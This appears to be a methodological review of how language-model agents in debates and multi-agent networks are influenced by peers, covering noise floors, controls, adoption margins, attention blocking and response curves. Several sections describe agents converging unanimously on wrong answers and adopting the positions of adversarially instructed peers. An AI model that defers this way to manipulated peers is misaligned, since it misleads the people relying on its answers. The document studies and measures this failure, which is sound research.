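In *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied language models playing Werewolf, a game in which players discuss who might secretly be a werewolf and vote to eliminate a suspect. They replayed days from 30 recorded games and rewrote one speaker's remarks in simpler or richer language while keeping the content the same. With simpler language, about 16% of the other players' votes differed from the original game. But when they replayed the same days without rewriting anything, 14.2% differed. The gap was only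 2.1 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −0.7 to 4.8.

Suppose a tester gives a model 200 questions. With the input unchanged, its answer differs between two runs on 12% of them. With a peer's message changed, its answer differs from the original on 30%. The excess is 18 points. If all the trials are independent, the standard error is

√(0.12 × 0.88 / 200 + 0.30 × 0.70 / 200) ≈ 0.040.

The 95% interval is 1.96 standard errors on either side, or about 10 to 26 points, so the model seems to respond to the peer. Without the noise floor, the tester would have reported 30% and overstated the effect considerably.

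The interval would be wrong if the 200 trials were really ten questions asked 20 times each. Some questions are easy to sway and others aren't, so the second trial on a question partly repeats what the first one showed. If two trials on the same question have a correlation of 0.3, the variance grows by a factor of

1 + (20 − 1) × 0.3 = 6.7.

The 200 trials then give about as much information as 30 independent ones, and the interval widens to roughly −2 to 38 points, which includes zero. Adding new questions would narrow it, but more repeats of the same ten would hardly help. Using the same questions in both conditions usually recovers some precision, because differences between questions partly cancel. The simplest correct analysis averages the trials for each question and treats each question as one observation. Li and colleagues did something similar by resampling whole games, so their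 4,335 replays counted as 30 units, one per game.

The noise floor also depends on the wording of the request. Hao and colleagues asked GPT-4o the same difficult science questions three times with identical prompts, and 22.4% of the pairs of answers disagreed. When they showed the model a fixed earlier answer, it changed 8.8% of its answers if told to answer again and 16.7% if told to reconsider. The runs that set the noise floor should therefore use the same instruction as the test.

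Much of this variation can come from hardware and software. Matteson (2026), in *Re-feeding Is Not Replaying*, stopped language models partway through solving a problem, swapped one token for the next most likely one, and estimated how much the swap changed the chance of a correct answer. In 9% to 23% of cases, two identical batches of requests with identical random seeds gave different results for whether the effect was positive, negative or zero. Feeding the earlier text back in as a new prompt, instead of continuing from the model's saved internal state, raised this rate by another 14 to 28 percentage points. The cause was rounding, which varies because the order in which a computer adds numbers depends on which requests it processes together. With software that removes this dependence, all the differences disappeared.

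Most of the disagreements were between no effect and a small one, and they roughly averaged out. But they make it risky to identify the particular moments when a peer's message mattered, since a second run may identify different ones. Averaging over repeated runs reduces errors that cancel, but *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026), which tests replays for programming agents, notes that it can't generally remove a systematic shift, such as when the replayed environment is always slightly easier than the original.

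An easy check on the replacement procedure is to run it with the original signal as the replacement. If the output changes, either the procedure is altering something else or the model's output varies between runs. *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* (2026) did this check for one component of a network that analyses galaxies, and the output for each of 320 galaxies did not change at all.

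### False positives and false negatives

A tester can wrongly attribute a response to dependence on a peer (a false positive) or miss dependence that exists (a false negative). Testing one agent built to use its peers and another built to ignore them, like Barton and colleagues' Springs and Chasers, helps reveal both errors. Each of the other controls detects a more specific error.

| Error | How it shows | Control |
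|---|---|---|
| **False positives** | | |
| The output varies by itself | Answers change about as often with the input unchanged | Repeat runs with the same input and instructions |
| The replacement is unfamiliar | Zeros or noise cause a large response, but ordinary signals don't | Real signals from similar episodes |
| Length or format changes | Unrelated text has the same effect as real peer text | Unrelated text of the same length in the same template |
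| The procedure changes something else | The output changes when the original signal goes back in | Put the original signal back |
| Repeats count as independent trials | The effect vanishes when each question or episode counts once | Resample whole questions or episodes |
| The tester makes many comparisons | One of many results is significant, and a new test doesn't repeat it | Choose the main comparison in advance, or correct for the number of tests |
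| The peer changes the reward directly | The receiver's return changes, but its actions don't | Compare the receiver's action probabilities |
| **False negatives** | | |
| The replacement matches the original | Many "changed" signals are identical to the real ones | Count the matches and test only signals that differ |
| The peer rarely varies its message | Every alternative drawn from the peer is the same | Try messages that the peer could send but seldom does |
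| The measure is too coarse | Probabilities change, but answers or rewards don't | Compare probabilities |
| Responses cancel | The average is near zero, but individual responses are large | Average the sizes of the responses |
| The response comes later | The next action is the same, but later ones differ | Plot the response against time |
| Another peer supplies the same information | Changing either peer does nothing, but changing both does | Change several peers at once |
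| There are too few trials | The interval includes both zero and a large effect | Add new questions or episodes |

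## Testing language-model agents that read each other's answers

A language model can write too many different messages to test them all, so tests on text compare a few chosen versions of what the receiver reads. Batra and colleagues built a set of 2,400 questions for these comparisons, divided equally among knowledge and reasoning, moral judgment, and safety. About 700 of the questions, such as whether a school should sort its pupils by ability, have no reference answer. On these, a change of position shows influence without anyone having to decide which position was right. They tested teams of three copies of the same model, using Qwen3.5-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-4-E4B.

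The main control is a condition called *reflection*. The agents answer the same questions for the same number of rounds and receive the same message each round, but without the other agents' responses. Any difference between debate and reflection should then come from those responses rather than from extra thinking time.

Without this control, a study can get even the direction of the effect wrong. In twelve-round runs with Llama, 70% of debating groups made no further changes after the first round of debate, compared with 14% of reflecting groups. The debating agents had stopped changing their answers because they had come to agree, so counting changes in the later rounds would wrongly suggest that peers had little influence. On questions where the agents had disagreed at the start, 94% to 99% of debating groups were unanimous by the end, depending on the model, compared with about 36% of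 reflecting groups.

In a smaller experiment, *BOUNDARY_SYNC*, Liu (2026) had GPT-4o agents give probability ratings over several rounds. Agents that received the average of their peers' ratings shifted their own about 20% less from round to round than isolated agents did. The effect disappeared when irrelevant encyclopedia text replaced the peers' average. But the messages also repeated each agent's own previous rating, which could have steadied its ratings by itself, and the experiment had no control for this. As Liu acknowledges, the 20% is therefore an upper limit on the peers' contribution.

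### How far a message moves the receiver

Because a count of changed answers misses smaller shifts in the receiver's probabilities, Batra and colleagues measure the *adoption margin*. If the receiver's previous answer was X and a disagreeing peer answered Y, the margin is

m = log p(Y) − log p(X).

Researchers find the two probabilities by adding the opening words of a final answer to the prompt and reading off how likely the model is to continue with each option letter. If the receiver gives X 60% and Y 30%, the margin is ln(30/60), or −0.69. If the peer's message reverses the probabilities, the margin becomes +0.69, a shift of 1.39. A shift of +0.69 doubles the odds of Y against X, wherever the receiver started.

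The researchers then gave the receiver four versions of the same round message: the peers' full responses, only their final answers, only their reasoning, or no peer text. For Qwen, the full responses raised the odds of the peer's answer about sevenfold compared with no peer text. The final answers alone raised them 1.8 times, and the reasoning alone 3.7 times. On a log scale, the effect of reasoning alone was 69% of the sum of these two separate effects. For Gemma it was 60%, although the full responses influenced Gemma far more, raising the log-odds by 5.23 compared with 1.95 for Qwen.

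These shares probably give reasoning too much credit. The reasoning-only version leaves out the final answer line, but reasoning that leads to Y often names Y already. The separate effects of the reasoning and the answer added up to the effect of the full message in Qwen, but their sum was 0.69 lower than that effect in Llama and 0.43 higher in Gemma. A tester can therefore measure how much a receiver responds to each version, but generally can't determine what fraction of the influence belongs to each part.

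The adoption margin also shows how much more weight a receiver gives to a peer's text when it is labeled as the receiver's own. A model might favor whatever it reads last, so the researchers varied where the slot for the receiver's own response appeared in the prompt. In a separate experiment, they described the peer as a professor or an ordinary member of the public, with a strong, poor or unknown record on similar questions. The table gives the shifts in the adoption margin.

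| What changes | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-4-E4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The text carries the receiver's own label instead of a peer's | 0.75 | 1.09 | 1.30 |
| The receiver's own slot moves to another position | −0.02 | 0.02 | −0.03 |
| The peer has a strong record instead of a poor one | 0.56 | 0.88 | 1.91 |
| The peer is a professor instead of a member of the public | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.79 |

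Position does not explain the preference for text under the receiver's own label. In the other comparison, all three models gave a peer described as a professor with a poor record less weight than a peer with no description. This result is more encouraging, because a peer's record is a better reason to believe it than its title.

### Answers that change before any reasoning

Debating models usually write out some reasoning before they give a revised answer. Batra and colleagues tested whether this reasoning causes the revision. They took responses in which the final answer differed from the previous one, deleted the reasoning and made the model answer immediately. If the immediate answer matched the revised one, they counted the change as already fixed before the reasoning.

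| Changed answers already fixed before any reasoning | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-4-E4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| After reading peers | 65.4% | 52.4% | 48.5% |
| In reflection | 22.3% | 35.4% | 12.6% |

Many peer-induced changes happen when the model reads the messages, and the model then defends an answer it would have given without reasoning. This limits what a transcript can reveal about why an agent changed its answer. It also means testing can take less compute, since an immediate answer captures a good part of the response and requires only one token. But a third to a half of the changes were not fixed before the reasoning began, so a tester who reads only immediate answers will miss them.

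The gap between the two conditions needs careful interpretation because the models picked their words at random from their own probabilities. Some of the changes in reflection presumably arose by chance partway through the reasoning, and no test at the start could have predicted them. The low figures for reflection may be due as much to random variation as to careful reconsideration.

For Qwen, the researchers also inserted other text before the forced answer. Neutral filler of the same length as the deleted reasoning left the gap at 47 percentage points. Reasoning about a different question shrank it to 4.6 points, which they take as evidence that arbitrary text in the form of reasoning doesn't preserve the effect. But most of the shrinkage came from the reflection condition, where the share of corrected answers rose from 22% to 48%, while in debate it fell only from 65% to 53%. On a question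 with two options, a model that abandons its old answer has to give the other one, so the unrelated reasoning may simply have confused the model.

### Blocking the path inside the model

With open models, a tester can leave the peer's message in the prompt and stop parts of the network from using it. In most language models, information moves between tokens through *attention*, which lets the computation at one token draw on the tokens before it. Batra and colleagues blocked attention from everything after the peers' messages to the messages themselves. They then calculated

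share removed = [m(normal) − m(blocked)] / [m(normal) − m(filler)].

Here m(filler) is the adoption margin when neutral text of the same length replaces the peers' messages. A share of 1 means blocking attention removes as much influence as replacing the messages does.

Blocking attention removed 132% of the influence in Llama and 117% in Gemma, but only 80% in Qwen. Every layer in Llama and Gemma uses attention, while only 8 of Qwen's 32 layers use the kind that a tester can block in this way. The other 24 carry earlier text forward in a running summary, so a peer's message can reach the answer through them. Tracing influence through attention alone would miss about a fifth of it in Qwen.

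Shares above 100% mean that the block did something besides removing the message, perhaps by putting the network in a state that didn't occur in training. If the block also overshot in Qwen, the other layers carry more than a fifth. Blocking an equally long stretch of the receiver's own earlier response increased the peers' influence in both Qwen and Gemma, so the drop in influence isn't a general result of removing context.

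The result also depends on where the tester blocks attention. Blocking it only at the token where the model gives its answer removed just 20% to 30% of the influence. The model evidently takes in most of the peer's message at earlier tokens and carries it forward to the answer.

### When everyone agrees on a wrong answer

Batra and colleagues measured how debate affected the group's accuracy by comparing the majority answer after three rounds with a vote on the agents' first answers. They used only questions on which every agent gave a readable answer at both the beginning and the end, because models often fail to finish their first answer in the required form. Including the unreadable answers would have made the gain from debate look like about three points. Without them, accuracy rose by 1.2 points for Qwen (from 88.0% to 89.2%), 1.2 for Gemma and 0.5 for Llama, though the Llama gain could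 be chance.

Debate had a clearer effect on how often all three agents agreed on a wrong answer. For Qwen, this happened on 9.8% of questions in debate and 6.6% in reflection. For Llama, the rates were 19.2% and 11.8%. Gemma's rate was 3.6 percentage points higher in debate.

Most of this agreement came from groups adopting the answer that already had two supporters. When Qwen groups began split two to one and ended unanimous, they settled on the initial majority's answer 76% of the time, whether their final answer was right or wrong. When the initial majority was wrong, 76% of Qwen groups agreed unanimously on that wrong answer after debate, compared with 54% after reflection.

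The count of effective independent voters summarizes this loss of independence. It is the number of independent agents whose average score would have the same variance as the average score of the three actual agents. Each agent scores 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and v is the variance of one agent's score. The average of n independent scores has a variance of v/n. The average of three scores has a variance of v(1 + 2ρ)/3 if each pair has correlation ρ. Setting the two variances equal gives n = 3/(1 + 2ρ). The counts after twelve rounds correspond to correlations of 0.90 to 0.97 in debate and 0.21 to 0.38 in reflection.

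The number of effective voters depends heavily on which questions are included. Agents that never communicate still tend to be right together on easy questions and wrong together on hard ones. Over all questions with a reference answer, three rounds of reflection left only 1.27 to 1.62 effective voters. Including only questions on which the agents initially disagreed raises the count, because it selects cases where they were not right or wrong together. The difference between debate and reflection on the same questions is more informative than either number.

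A low count also does not mean that the answers are poor. Three agents that always agree count as one voter, even if they are right 95% of the time.

### A slope for sensitivity to peers

Many messages vary by degree, unlike answers in debates about facts, which have only a few possibilities. In *ValueFlow*, Liu, Liu and Shen (2026) measured how strongly a model endorses 56 human values, such as equality, wealth or respect for tradition. They wrote ten yes-or-no questions for each value. A language model scores each answer from 0 to 10 for how far it leans towards yes. Scores are reversed for questions on which "yes" means rejecting the value. The agent's score for each value is the average of the ten.

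The test works as follows:

1. Five peers answer the questions, in at most 50 words each.
2. The tester replaces some of the peers' answers with answers from agents under instructions to hold the value very strongly or to reject it. An automatic search chooses instructions that push the scores as close as possible to 10 or 0.
3. The receiver reads all five answers and gives its own.
4. The tester repeats this over 11 settings, which vary the strength and direction of the change.
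5. The tester fits a straight line through the results,

y = βx̄ + c,

where x̄ is the peers' average score, y is the receiver's score and c is a constant. The slope β is the receiver's *susceptibility*. If β is 0.6 and the peers' average falls from 8 to 3, the receiver's score should fall by 3 points. If β is 0, the peers make no difference.

| Model | Mean β over 56 values |
|---|---|
| Gemma3-27B | 0.61 |
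| Qwen3-8B | 0.56 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0.45 |
| GPT-4o | 0.41 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.32 |

The averages conceal large differences between values. For Qwen3-8B, β was about 1 for detachment from worldly concerns and for preserving one's public image, so the receiver's score moved point for point with its peers' average. It was much lower for concern for others and for the wider world, at 0.45 on average. The line fitted reasonably well for most values, with a median R² of about 0.75 for Qwen3-8B. (What a straight line implies about the number of peers is a separate matter.)

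Liu and colleagues gave the peers either the same background or different ones, for example by telling each to answer as a specialist in some field from some country. Average scores were mostly the same in both conditions, but β was higher when the backgrounds differed, meaning that more varied peers had more influence. That may be reasonable, because agreement among five people is better evidence when they started from different points. It also means that the average score doesn't fully describe what the receiver has read.

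Peers with strong views also tend to sound confident, and a receiver might respond to the confidence alone. In a check on ten values, the researchers told the peers to be assertive without telling them which view to take. The receiver's score then ranged over 1.9 points on average, compared with 6.1 when the peers promoted or rejected the value. The researchers conclude that about two thirds of the response comes from the content. This assumes that the effects of tone and content are additive, which the debate experiments give some reason to doubt.

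The receiver's prompt includes an instruction to examine the other agents' answers but no earlier answer of its own, which probably raises every β in the table. A receiver that could see its previous answer might well stick to it more.

### What the scoring model does to the slope

Both numbers in the regression come from a language model's ratings. Depending on the kind of error in those ratings, β could partly reflect how the model rates text.

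Random scoring errors have little effect on β, the slope of the fitted line. Errors in the peers' scores flatten the line slightly, while errors in the receiver's scores only scatter the points around it. Across 24 versions of the scorer, with different models, settings and wordings, the typical spread in the rating of a single answer was 0.58 points. If the peers' average had a standard deviation of 3 and contained an error of that size, β would shrink by about 4%. Averaging over several peers and ten questions should reduce the shrinkage further.

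Some questions may well be scored in the wrong direction, since human readers agreed with the intended direction for 87% of a sample. This has little effect on the results because the same question is used to score both the peers and the receiver, so an error reverses both scores and doesn't change the slope.

Errors that affect the peers' scores differently from the receiver's are more serious. They can arise because the perturbed peers write extreme answers, while the receiver usually writes moderate ones. Suppose the peers' true average runs from 0 to 10 and the receiver's from 3 to 7, so the true slope is 0.4. If the scorer tends not to use the ends of its scale and rates the peers from 1 to 9, the measured slope is 0.5. The measured slope, β, could also be too low. The search for good instructions favored those whose answers the scoring model rated as extreme, so it may have found wording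 that affects the scorer's ratings more than it affects the receiver. The peers' scores would then be more extreme than their answers.

Liu and colleagues found that their scorer's ratings had a rank correlation of 0.83 with human ratings. They also report a correlation of 0.86 between two scoring models, but they describe it in one place as a correlation between the ratings and in another as one between the resulting orders of the 56 slopes. On new questions that weren't used in the search for instructions, the order of the slopes had a correlation of only 0.60 with the original order. These checks support saying that a model is more sensitive on one value than on another when the difference is large. They don't show that a β of 0.6 is accurate, because a scorer that inflated every slope by a quarter would leave the order unchanged. Researchers could test the slopes' sizes directly by having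 people score the peers' and the receiver's answers in a few settings and then refitting the line.

### Following a change through a network

A diagram of a multi-agent system usually shows which agents can read which. *Social Networks of LLM Agents* (2026) calls this exposure and distinguishes it from realized influence. ValueFlow measures how far a change in one agent actually gets, with a quantity called *system susceptibility*:

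SS = average over output agents of |y(perturbed) − y(baseline)| / Δ.

Δ is the distance between the perturbed agent's normal score and the extreme that the tester pushes it towards. If an agent normally scores 7 and the tester pushes it towards 0, Δ is 7. If the scores of two output agents then change by 2.1 and 0.7, SS is (2.1/7 + 0.7/7)/2, or 0.2.

If β described each agent perfectly and every agent read all the agents in the previous layer, each layer would multiply a change by β. After three layers, 94% of the change would remain for a β of 0.98, 21% for 0.59 and 2% for 0.28. In a layered network of this kind, with five agents per layer, changes persisted for the value with the highest β and died out quickly for the one with the lowest.

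SS was much harder to predict in other networks. The researchers combined β with the share of output agents that a change could reach and the number of other inputs the perturbed agent had. Across 144 combinations of value, network and starting point, this prediction explained only 12% of the variation in SS. In a star-shaped network, where everything passes through one central agent, measured SS was slightly lower when predicted SS was higher. A slope estimated from five peers in one kind of prompt is evidently a poor predictor for an agent in a different position.

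SS has two weaknesses. First, averaging can hide a badly affected agent. In one set of runs the mean SS was 0.10, but the output agent that changed most typically moved 2.4 times as far as the average one. Second, the formula discards the direction of each change, so ordinary variation in an agent's answers makes SS positive even if no influence reaches that agent. With a Δ of 7, an SS of 0.10 is a movement of 0.7 points on a ten-point scale, so it needs to be compared with the noise floor from runs in which no agent was perturbed.

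An agent's role can also matter more than its general sensitivity. Liu and colleagues set up a chain in which one agent outlined an opinion piece, another drafted it and a third polished it. They told only the first to hold a particular value. For national security, their second scorer rated all three stages at 7 on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 4 when no agent had the instruction. With a β of 0.81, the two later steps should have reduced the 3-point rise to about 2 points. Some weakening may have gone undetected because the scale ends at 7. A drafter's job is to follow the outline, so an agent that does its job in this chain will depend almost completely on the agent before it.

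### Which model persuades which

Debates between copies of one model can't show whether influence depends on which model is the speaker or which is the receiver. *Peer Influence across Heterogeneous AI Models* (Laustsen, Petersen and colleagues, 2026) paired different models and had each take both roles. It calls the receiver the "judge", although the receiver doesn't score anything.

Both models first label the same text ten times on their own, with a short explanation each time. The task is to decide whether a remark is sarcastic, whether a statement is positive, or whether the answer to a commonsense question is yes. Where the labels differ, the receiver sees one of its own answers and one of the peer's, and labels the text ten more times. If it called a remark sarcastic in two runs out of ten alone and in nine out of ten after seeing the peer call it sarcastic, the shift is 0.7. The researchers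 scale these shifts so that a complete change counts as 1, and average those toward the peer's label into an *influence score*. Shifts away from the peer's label count toward a separate *backfiring score*.

Influence was strong, with scores above 0.5 for most pairs. Scores depended more on the receiver than on the peer, as averages had a standard deviation of 0.19 across receivers and 0.10 across peers. Gemma-27b was the easiest to influence on every task, with averages of 0.78 to 0.89, while gpt-20b averaged only 0.28 on sarcasm. Within the Gemma and Llama families, small models influenced large ones about as much as large ones influenced small ones.

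Models that answered more consistently across repeated runs were generally easier to sway (a rank correlation of 0.61). Gemma-27b gave the same label in all ten runs for 98% of the sarcasm texts, yet it was the easiest to sway. One likely reason is that this consistency didn't reflect confidence. Gemma-27b called 92% of the remarks sarcastic, although only about half were, so it seems to have been repeating a default answer that it changed as soon as it was shown an argument.

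The contents of the prompt could matter as much as the choice of model. When qwen-72b could see its own earlier answer, it had an influence score of 0.13 when llama-70b disagreed with it. The score rose to 0.76 when the researchers removed that earlier answer. Llama-70b scored 0.53 in the reverse pairing both times, so changing the prompt template can reverse a ranking of models by susceptibility. Removing the explanations from both sides also made qwen-72b much easier to influence (0.53), presumably because it lost its own argument along with the peer's.

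The same test casts doubt on some of the backfiring. Suppose a receiver calls a remark sarcastic in 40% of runs when alone. In the next round, it sees one of its own "literal" answers beside a peer's "sarcastic" one. If it simply repeats its "literal" answer, the share of "sarcastic" answers falls to zero, and the study counts this as backfiring of −0.4 even though the peer had no effect. Removing the earlier answer cut backfiring from −0.58 to −0.03 in qwen-72b, which fits this explanation, but only from −0.27 to −0.23 in llama-70b. A round in which the receiver sees its own answer and no peer's, like Batra and colleagues' reflection condition, would distinguish reacting against the peer from repeating an earlier answer.

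Laustsen and colleagues also exchanged the two models' answers, so that each receiver saw its own text as the peer's and the peer's text as its own. Both receivers still leaned more towards gpt-20b's text than its original position would explain, and the researchers conclude that content matters more than who presents it. This is compatible with the strong effect of authorship that Batra and colleagues found, because they compared identical texts under different labels, whereas the texts here differed in length. Gpt-20b's explanations averaged 23 words and llama-70b's seven. Gpt-20b's score as a receiver rose from 0.11 to only 0.39 when its own reasoning was labelled as a peer's, which suggests that the label still lowered the score.

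### How much the receiver should depend on its peers

None of these measures establishes how much an agent should depend on its peers. A β of 0.6 might be too high or too low, depending on what the peers know. Chu and Shen (2026), in *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, set a target by designing tasks in which they specify the probability of everything each agent might observe. They can then use Bayes' rule to calculate the exact probability an agent should give after any combination of messages.

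In one task, agents have to judge whether a machine is faulty from separate sensors that are each right 70% of the time. Suppose the prior probability of a fault is 50% and the receiver's own sensor indicates one. If a peer's sensor agrees, the probability of a fault should be 84%. If it disagrees, the two readings cancel and the probability should be 50%. Changing the peer's message from agreement to disagreement should therefore move the receiver from 84% to 50%, a drop of 1.69 in log-odds. A receiver that moved from 80% to 60%, a drop of 0.98, would be reacting only 58% as much as it should. Chu and Shen compare whole ways of communicating instead of changing single messages, but their tasks would suit such a test well.

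The correct amount of dependence on other agents is sometimes zero. For example, one agent may know which of two connectors a customer ordered while another knows which one the shop delivered, with all combinations equally likely. Whichever connector it sees, each agent can truthfully say only that there is a 50% chance the order is right. A receiver should ignore these two reports, but if the agents send the connector types instead, it should rely on them entirely. In a fuller version with capacity and temperature requirements, combining the agents' probabilities gave the right answer in 44 of 60 cases, while sending the underlying facts gave it in all 60. The difference came from the form of the messages, since both Qwen models in the study had reported their probabilities exactly.

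Shared evidence creates the opposite danger, of depending on peers too much. Suppose all three agents see the same inspection report, which is 75% reliable and indicates a fault, and each has its own sensor that also indicates one. Each agent should then put the probability at 87.5%. Multiplying their odds gives 343 to 1, but this counts the inspection three times. The correct rule subtracts the repeats:

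log-odds(all evidence) = sum of the agents' log-odds − (n − 1) × log-odds(shared evidence).

Here n is the number of agents. The odds fall to 38 to 1, a probability of 97.4% instead of 99.7%. The rule requires the agents' private evidence to be independent given the true state and the shared evidence.

A receiver can also fail to use a message that contains everything it needs. In a look-up task, Qwen3.5-27B received a complete table of 1,024 entries in compressed form and was told which entry to find. It answered 22 of 25 cases correctly. With the same prompts and a reasoning limit eight times as large, it answered all 25 correctly. Under the smaller limit, a test that changed the relevant entry would have found too little dependence, even though the model was capable of using the message.

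The smaller Qwen3.5-9B made a different mistake. Sometimes an agent did not say which entry it wanted, so the receiver could not know which part of the table mattered and should have given a probability of about 50%. All 18 of Qwen3.5-9B's errors in the two forms of exchange where agents took turns came from such cases, and in 17 of them the model was completely certain of its answer.

Chu and Shen's method needs known probabilities, which ordinary debates don't have, but a tester can sometimes work out part of the target. In Batra and colleagues' debates, copies of the same model wrote every response, so the label "your own" gave no information about which text was more likely to be right. The receivers' preference for text with that label is hard to justify on the evidence, although they may not have known that their peers were copies.

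A tester could also state the agents' reliability in numbers. Suppose a question has two options, and the receiver is right 70% of the time and the peer 90%. If their mistakes are independent, the peer is right in 79% of their disagreements. If their mistakes overlap, so that both are right on 68% of questions instead of 63%, the peer is right in 92% of them. Shared mistakes make agreement less informative, but they also leave fewer cases in which the receiver is right and the peer is wrong. A receiver that knows about the overlap should therefore defer to the peer more often when they disagree.

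## How the response grows with the number of perturbed peers

A receiver may adjust a little for each peer whose signal changes, ignore changes until most peers' signals have changed, or react fully to the first change and hardly at all to the rest. A test that changes only one peer's signal, or all of them together, can't distinguish these receivers. Distinguishing them requires a *response curve*, which plots the size of the receiver's response against the number of perturbed peers.

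### Measuring the curve

For a receiver with N peers, the procedure is as follows:

1. Fix the situation, the receiver's own input and the total number of peers, N.
2. Pick k of the peers at random and replace their signals. Leave the other peers' signals as they are.
3. Shuffle the order in which the N signals appear in the receiver's input.
4. Compare the receiver's output with its output when it gets the original signals in the same order.
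5. Repeat with new random picks and new orders, and do this for every k from 0 to N.

At k = 0 the input doesn't change, so the response measured there is the noise floor. With five peers there are only 32 ways to choose which ones to change, so a tester can run them all instead of sampling.

Shuffling the peers matters because some receivers give more weight to whichever peer comes first. Shehata and Li (2026), in *The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning*, showed models the opinions of simulated "auditors" who backed a wrong answer. Reversing the order of two auditors raised accuracy from 37% to 61% in the largest case. If a tester always altered the peers at the end of the list, they could mistake the effect of those peers' position for the effect of how many were altered.

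The tester also has to decide whether the altered signals should agree. Three peers that give the same false answer may sway a receiver more than three that give different ones. For agents that move, displacing two teammates by equal amounts in opposite directions leaves their average position unchanged, so a receiver that steers by the average won't react.

Many studies instead add peers who all give the false answer, so no peer ever contradicts it. Adding peers also makes the input longer and reduces each peer's share of the group, from the whole group when there is one peer to a tenth when there are ten.

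The two designs can give different curves for the same receiver. Suppose a receiver moves a fixed fraction of the way from its own view towards its peers' average. If the tester perturbs more and more peers in a group of ten, each one shifts the average by the same amount, so the response grows linearly. If the tester instead adds peers who all give the same view, the average is the same for one peer as for ten, so the response appears with the first peer and then stays level. A plateau in the second design therefore doesn't mean that the receiver has stopped reading the later peers.

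### Four shapes

Let R(k) be the size of the response when k of the N peers have changed.

| Shape | Formula | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | R(k) = βΔk/N | The receiver follows the average signal, and every peer counts equally |
| Saturating | R(k) = R_max(1 − e^(−k/s)) | The first few changes have most of the effect |
| Threshold | R(k) = 0 if k/N ≤ θ, and R_max if k/N > θ | The receiver reacts only when a large enough share of its peers has changed |
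| Flat | R(k) = 0 | The receiver doesn't depend on these signals in this situation, at least for this replacement |

Δ is how far each altered signal moves, and β is the receiver's susceptibility to its peers' average score. R_max is the largest response, s controls how quickly the curve levels off, and θ is the share of peers that has to change.

As an example of the linear shape, suppose five peers all start at 5 on a scale from 0 to 10, and β is 0.56, the average slope for Qwen3-8B in Liu and colleagues' study of human values. Moving one peer from 5 to 10 raises the peers' average from 5 to 6 and the receiver's score by 0.56. Moving two peers raises the receiver's score by 1.12, and moving all five raises it by 2.8. The formula also predicts that moving one peer by 5 points has the same effect as moving all five by 1 point, since the average is 6 either way. This prediction is worth testing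 because a receiver that gives extra weight to extreme opinions would respond more to the single peer.

In the saturating formula with s = 1, the first altered peer produces 63% of the maximum response, the second adds 23% and the third 9%. A receiver that rechecks its work as soon as anyone disagrees might behave roughly like this.

Averaging over many questions can hide the shape of the response on individual questions. Suppose a receiver has a sharp threshold on every question, but a fifth of the questions need one changed peer, another fifth need two, and so on up to five. The share of changed answers then rises in a straight line, by 20 points with each peer, even though the receiver does not respond to the average of its peers on any question. Separate curves for each question would show the thresholds.

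### When peers mask one another

Suppose five peers all answer A, and the receiver adopts whatever answer most of them give. If one or two peers switch to B, the majority is still A, so the receiver still answers A. If a third peer switches, the receiver answers B.

The receiver depends only on its peers, but a tester who changes one peer at a time gets no response in any of five trials and wrongly reports that it doesn't depend on them. Redundant information causes the same failure. If two teammates both report the prey's location and the receiver can use either report, deleting one report has no effect, but deleting both leaves the receiver without the location.

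The single-peer test fails because the other peers agree. If the peers had started out split three to two, changing one of the three would have reversed the answer. So a tester should also change one peer after changing some of the others. The *Shapley value*, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among those who produced it, does this systematically.

Imagine changing the peers one after another in a random order. A peer's Shapley value is the average change in the receiver's output when that peer's turn comes. In the majority example, the answer reverses when the third peer changes, and each peer is equally likely to be third, so each has a value of one fifth. The general formula for peer i is

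φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (N − |S| − 1)! / N! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ].

S runs over every set of peers that leaves out peer i, |S| is the number of peers in the set, and v(S) is the response when exactly those peers have changed. In the example, only sets of two contribute. The six such sets each have a weight of 2! × 2!/5! = 1/30, which again gives one fifth. The peers' values add up to the response when every peer has changed.

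The exact calculation needs v for all 2^N sets of peers, which is 32 sets for five peers, 1,024 for ten and more than a million for twenty. If the tester runs each set 20 times on 100 questions to average out noise, five peers require 64,000 runs and ten require about two million. Sampling random orders takes fewer runs for large groups. With twenty peers, 200 random orders involve at most 4,200 sets.

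Very different receivers can have the same Shapley values, so these values don't replace the curve. The table gives the responses of four receivers, each with five interchangeable peers, where 1 is a complete change of answer.

| How the receiver responds | k = 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Value of each peer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to the number changed | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 | 1/5 |
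| As soon as one peer changes | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/5 |
| When a majority has changed | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/5 |
| Only when all five have changed | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/5 |

If the peers are interchangeable, each peer's Shapley value is the full response divided by N, so there is no need for the full Shapley calculation. Shapley values are useful when peers differ. Suppose a receiver gives three votes to a peer it trusts and one vote to each of four others, and follows whichever answer has at least four of the seven votes. Changing any single peer doesn't reverse the receiver's answer, but the trusted peer has a Shapley value of 3/5 and the others have 1/10 each.

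This receiver's average response for k = 0 to 5 is 0, 0, 0.4, 0.6, 1 and 1. The receiver applies a sharp rule, but the curve looks gradual because the result for two or three changed peers depends on whether the trusted peer is among them. The tester should therefore record which peers changed, as well as how many.

### Language models in groups of fixed size

The closest match to this design is an experiment in *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives* (Ko, Shin and colleagues, 2026). A "representative" agent reads five peers' answers, each with a one-sentence reason, and then gives a final answer. The researchers told between zero and five of the peers to argue for the same wrong option and shuffled the order of the answers. In the main experiment, the representative and all its peers are copies of one model.

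The table shows the representative's accuracy on questions about gender identity from BBQ, a test of social bias. The passage contains the answer to the "answerable" questions but not to the "unanswerable" ones, where the correct reply is that the answer is unknown.

| Receiver and questions | No wrong peers | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, unanswerable | 99.4% | 99.4% | 99.0% | 93.7% | 56.5% | 7.4% |
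| Qwen2.5-14B, answerable | 83.4% | 81.4% | 65.1% | 40.2% | 27.3% | 19.7% |
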